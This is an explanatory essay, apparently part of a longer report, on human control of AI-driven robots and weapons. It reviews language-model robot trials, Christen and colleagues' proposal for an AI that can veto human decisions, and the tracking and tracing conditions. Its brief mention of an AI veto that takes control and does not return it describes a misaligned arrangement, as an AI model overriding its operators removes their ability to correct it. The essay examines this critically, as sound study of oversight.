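Each robot in the 2020 trial had a fairly narrow job. General-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now steer robots through many different tasks. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by the AI company Anthropic in July, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected several such models to simulated robots and to a real four-legged one, the Unitree Go2. They found that performance depended as much on the robot's body and the means of control as on the model. One model completed 6 percent of a set of robot-arm tasks on its own, and 32 percent with a movable pointer that identified objects in the camera image and gave their distance.

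The runs on the real robot were less successful. One model detected a small trash can, wrongly classified it as out of the way, and walked the robot into it. Another detected its target's reflection in a glass door and steered toward the door until someone stopped the robot. None of the models could complete a loop of the office corridors.

Such a robot would probably rate red on predictability, which is for behaviour that is hard to predict, especially across a broad range of tasks. The criterion carries more weight the more machine learning is involved. Amber is for rare surprises that people can explain afterwards and that have no serious consequences. An evaluator might argue for amber because the two mishaps were harmless and easy enough to explain, but failures in these runs weren't rare. The buyer could improve the rating by limiting the robot to a few well-tested tasks in one building,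 because the criterion covers only the intended use. Even then, the rating would apply only to that combination of model, robot and controls. Berman and colleagues similarly conclude that evaluators must treat a model's level of access as a core part of the system.

The criterion on training data covers whether operators can see the initial data in order to understand the machine's behaviour. A robot of this kind would almost certainly get a red rating, because red applies when nobody can reproduce how the system learned, and companies rarely release the full training data of their leading language models. Nearly every such robot would get the same rating, so the criterion wouldn't help a buyer choose between them. Access to the data might not help operators much either, since they could hardly search all of it for the reason a model mistook a reflection for the real thing.

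Some of what these robots learn isn't in the initial data. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models practise each task five times with a simulated humanoid. They keep only the notes and code they have written, and are then tested in new rooms and under new lighting. Operators could read such notes, and might learn more from them than from the training data. Extending the criterion to cover the notes would make sense.

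Ratings would also go out of date quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in November 2026 language models held the top two places in an evaluation company's index of robot-control systems. Nine of the top ten systems had come out in the previous three months, so the failures that Berman and colleagues saw in July may already be weak evidence about the best systems. A buyer would have to repeat the assessment whenever the supplier changed the model.

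## What do Christen and his co-authors say human control should mean?

Christen and his co-authors want people to stay morally responsible for decisions about life and death, but they doubt that having a person supervise a machine achieves this. In *Who is controlling whom?*, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) propose reversing the usual roles, so that a person decides first and an AI system checks the decision and can object to it.

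Christen and Burri wrote this opinion paper with Serhiy Kandul of the University of Zurich and Pascal Vörös of armasuisse, which had funded the 2017 report. They start from their dissatisfaction with the phrase "meaningful human control", which had spread from the talks on autonomous weapons to the AI principles of companies and international organisations without its implications becoming clear. Burri had criticised it in 2019 as lacking substance.

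### Two levels and four arrangements

The paper separates two levels of control. On the oversight level, commanders choose the tactics for a mission. On the operative level, others carry them out. If a drone maps a disaster area, for example, its speed, height and flight time are operative matters, while the decision to map the area again in the hope of finding more victims belongs to oversight. Either a human or an AI system can be the main actor on each level, which gives four arrangements:

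| Oversight | Operation | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | The traditional chain of command |
| Human | AI | Meaningful human control, the focus of the current debate |
| AI | Human | The AI system advises and can veto |
| AI | AI | Not discussed, because it seemed a distant possibility in 2023 |

Christen and colleagues concede that real operations are more complex and may have more than two levels. They also limit the scheme to decisions made during a mission, so it leaves out how engineers design a system and whether a commander should use one.

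Christen and his co-authors nevertheless use these excluded decisions to dismiss the idea of an AI system wholly independent of humans. People build such systems, choose their training data, maintain them and decide when to use them. Talk of "fully autonomous" systems, let alone superintelligent ones, is therefore, in their view, "beside the point". This is a fair description of the systems that existed in 2023, but they also claim that humans will always be involved, which is a forecast and needs its own argument. Their reasoning also doesn't rebut critics of autonomous weapons, who can agree that somebody designed and launched the weapon and still object that nobody decided on the particular attack.

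### Two experiments on human oversight

To stop a machine from making a mistake, a supervisor has to predict the mistake. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, including Christen and Burri, tested how well people can do this in *Human control redressed* (2023). In June 2022, 119 students played a video game in which they tried to land a spaceship between two flags, and succeeded about one time in ten. They then watched the first half to three quarters of recorded landings, 20 by an AI system and 20 by a human operator, and guessed how each would end.

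The students predicted correctly about 68 percent of the time for the human pilot and 58 percent for the AI system. Answering "success" every time would have done slightly better than 58 percent, since 60 percent of the recorded landings succeeded. The students didn't notice the difference between their results, and when asked, they estimated that they had got about the same number right for both pilots. Students who were better at landing the spaceship were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate, so training supervisors in the task itself may not help.

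Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two pilots flew. The human tended to steady the ship above the landing area and then descend, while the AI system first flew outside the flags and then slid along the ground between them. The gap remained when students didn't know who was flying, which suggests that prejudice about machines didn't cause it.

The experiment's design limits what it shows about real supervisors. The students got no feedback on their guesses, whereas someone who worked with the same machine for months could learn how it tends to behave. The researchers also made both pilots succeed equally often, although AI systems trained for this game are normally much better at it than people. An unpredictable machine that seldom fails may still be the safer choice, and Kandul and colleagues accept that users must weigh performance against predictability. The AI pilot was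 also a neural network trained by trial and error on this one game. Newer systems that can describe their plans in words might be easier to predict, if the descriptions are accurate.

The other experiment, on trust and blame, was reported in *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022). It had 428 online participants act as drone operators. Some chose where to bring down a terrorist drone carrying a bomb toward a football stadium, and others chose where to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. They had 30 seconds for each choice, and no option was obviously right. For example, one delivery had an 83 percent chance of saving 34 people, and another had a 51 percent chance of saving 87. The first was more likely to save someone, but the second would save more people on average, about 44 instead of 28.

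Each participant worked with a human expert and with an AI system. For some participants the expert, human or AI, only gave advice, while for others it made a decision that they could veto. Participants considered the AI system more capable than the human expert but less morally trustworthy. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the human expert's moral responsibility for harm at 4.4 on average and the AI system's at 2.6. They rated the programmer's at 3.7 and the seller's at 3.8. In the last two of their four decisions with each expert, participants overruled the AI system slightly less often than the human.

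People may therefore rely on a machine without holding it responsible, and look for someone else to blame when it fails. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a human with little say in the decision could become the scapegoat. The experts in their study never gave clearly bad advice, so it can't show whether supervisors catch a machine's errors. The instructions also told participants that the final responsibility was theirs, which may explain why they felt equally responsible with either expert. The study doesn't settle who deserves responsibility, because it measured only how laypeople assign it.

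### The proposal: a human decides and an AI system can veto

Christen and colleagues use these studies to raise two doubts about human oversight. Supervisors may be unable to foresee a machine's mistakes, and they may become "moral scapegoats" for mistakes they could hardly have prevented. Christen's team illustrates both doubts with the stadium scenario. Defence drones with net guns can bring down the terrorist drone, but it is flying over populated areas and its bomb will probably explode on impact.

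Under human oversight, the AI system works out where a crash would do the least harm and proposes a site, which the operator can confirm or replace. It picks a park with few people in it. The operator is in a hurry and accepts, but the local kindergarten is holding its garden party there, and many children die. The public will blame the operator, who had little chance to second-guess the system.

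In the reversed arrangement, the AI system predicts the drone's path and displays possible crash sites but doesn't recommend one. The operator checks who is in the park and chooses another site, where more people are likely to die. The system then intervenes to recommend the park, but the operator makes the final decision. Christen and colleagues argue that this choice clearly belongs to a human, who would rightly take the blame if it went wrong.

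They set four conditions for using such an arrangement:

- The AI system must predict human mistakes at least as well as other humans do.
- Protocols must specify how people should act on its recommendations, so that it is clear who is responsible.
- It must reduce the operator's stress and uncertainty, even though its advice is one more thing to take in under time pressure.
- Its designers must consider a veto that prevents obvious human errors, and decide when people may override it.

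Christen and his co-authors say the reversal may help people think about control and lead to a sounder distribution of responsibility, but they don't present it as a complete solution.

### Problems with the veto

Neither experiment shows that an AI system can meet the first condition. In the spaceship game, only people made predictions, about a machine and about another person. Christen and colleagues suggest that mistakes may be easier to foresee when humans do the operative work, but the evidence for this comes from human observers, whom the proposal would replace with an AI system.

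Later research offers the condition some support. *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (2024) describes assistants that predict when a person is about to lose control in a virtual balancing task and suggest corrections. In a test with 20 people who had poor information about their position, some assistants improved performance. But balancing, unlike choosing between groups of victims, has a clear measure of success. Assistants trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, were more effective, but people trusted and liked them less. Such distrust could be a problem for a veto that an operator may have to accept within seconds.

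The two versions of the stadium example also differ in more than the order of decisions. The operator checks the park only in the second version, and that alone explains the better choice. An operator under the usual arrangement could also check the park and reject it, and a hurried operator who decided first might choose it without the machine's help. It is plausible that people look more carefully when no machine has already given them an answer, but neither study tested this.

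The closest evidence, a study by Tolmeijer and colleagues, is discouraging. Whether the expert advised or decided made no significant difference to participants' trust or reliance. It also didn't change how responsible they held themselves or the expert. But the two versions were similar, because participants saw the expert's preferred option in both. A direct test would have half the operators choose before seeing any recommendation, and would include some bad advice from the AI system.

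The reversal may not protect the operator from unfair blame either. In the second version, the AI system still recommends a park full of children, and the operator can save them only by rejecting its advice. If the operator yields, the children die and the operator is on record as having first chosen another site and then given in. If the operator refuses and more people die elsewhere, the operator is on record as having ignored a warning. The operator would get the blame in both cases, perhaps more than a supervisor who had merely failed to notice the party.

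Christen and colleagues describe the machine's veto in two ways. They write that the AI system can alter the human's decision, but in their example it only makes a recommendation. If the veto is final, the machine decides every disputed case, and the responsibility gap returns. If the operator can always override it, the veto is only a second opinion, which won't stop a confident operator from making an obvious mistake. The schema's criterion on overriding wrong decisions fits the second version better, since a machine that takes control and doesn't return it is rated red.

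Aviation has rules for a similar problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that modern airliners have collision-avoidance systems that steer them away from other aircraft. Pilots normally defer to the system in a split-second emergency, but they may overrule it in some cases, such as when the other pilot is obviously ignoring it. A security force could write similar rules for an AI veto, but this would be harder because everyone agrees that a collision is bad, while people disagree about whether an operator may accept more deaths to spare children.

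Past incidents support having both human and machine checks. In *Drohnen und Roboter in den Streitkräften*, a book on military drones and robots, Vörös, Schäfli and Höpflinger describe how a Soviet warning system reported American missile launches in 1983 because sunlight was reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter jet, killing all 290 people on board. Analysts disagree about the causes, but some think more automation could have compensated for the human errors.

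A veto that only stopped a ship from firing might have saved the airliner. It would help less in the stadium case, where holding fire would let the bomb reach the crowd. There the AI system would have to favour one group of victims over another, the kind of decision Christen and colleagues want to leave to humans.

### Control through design: tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio co-wrote the schema but not the 2023 paper. He and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven think control can lie with designers, programmers or commanders as well as with the operator. They build on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to machines and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

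The first is *tracking*, which means that the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts around it. For the facts, they use a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks the presence of children if it would detect any who were there and would not report any if there were none. A system can have a good record and still fail this test. One image classifier successfully distinguished wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system must also change its behaviour when the relevant human reasons change, for instance when commanders learn that the people at a target are armed men and not children.

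The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car during an accident but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Suppose that programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then no single person meets the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap.

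On this account, the stadium system has the same fault in both versions. If it counts people but can't identify them as children, and this matters to the people who deploy it, it fails the tracking condition regardless of who decides first. Better data or a rule requiring someone to look at the site might correct the fault. Blame might then fall on a designer who knew about the missing data or a commander who never asked about it, and not only on the operator. The 2023 paper sets design and deployment aside, so its argument can't lead to this conclusion. This simplifies its scheme but is a serious omission in an argument about scapegoats.

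Tracking and tracing don't require a human decision just before each attack. A highly autonomous weapon could in principle remain under meaningful human control if its commanders understood it well and used it only where it was reliable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not think the robots of 2018 met this standard. They thought a robot that could start an attack unsupervised on an unstructured battlefield would not be under meaningful human control. The spaceship experiment gives another reason for caution, because people who don't notice how badly they predict a machine may lack the understanding that tracing requires.

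The account also leaves open whose reasons a system should track and exactly how reliable it has to be. It doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because such a commander is clearly culpable. The conditions also don't settle what an operator should do in the 30 seconds before a drone reaches a stadium, which is the problem Christen and colleagues address. But an AI system with a veto would have to meet the tracking and tracing conditions before anyone could sensibly rely on it, so the design question comes first, as it does in the schema.

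### Christen's own statements on autonomous weapons

On his own, Christen mostly raises questions about responsibility. In *Difficult to Pigeonhole*, a 2018 University of Zurich profile, Stöcklin quotes him as saying that it is time for a debate about how humans and autonomous technology interact. Christen describes digitalization as mainly a societal rather than a technological issue. The profile presents autonomous weapons as the clearest example of digitalization's moral implications.

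In November 2022, Christen spoke at a workshop that the University of Zurich held with armasuisse's Swiss Drone and Robotics Centre. He gave the same warning about scapegoats that appears in the 2023 paper, according to *Controlling Autonomous Systems in the Security Sector* (Schenk and Vörös, 2022). Linda Eggert of the University of Oxford, who also spoke at the workshop, questioned whether meaningful human control could resolve the main concerns about autonomous weapons. Christen does not take a side on a ban in either the profile or the workshop report.

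Christen and the Drone and Robotics Centre have since produced a nine-part video podcast in which experts on defence, law, arms control and ethics discuss how to ensure human control over autonomous weapons. Gander (2024) announced the series in *Video podcast SDRC «Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Control»*. Christen and Burri also gave a joint interview in the book by Vörös and colleagues.
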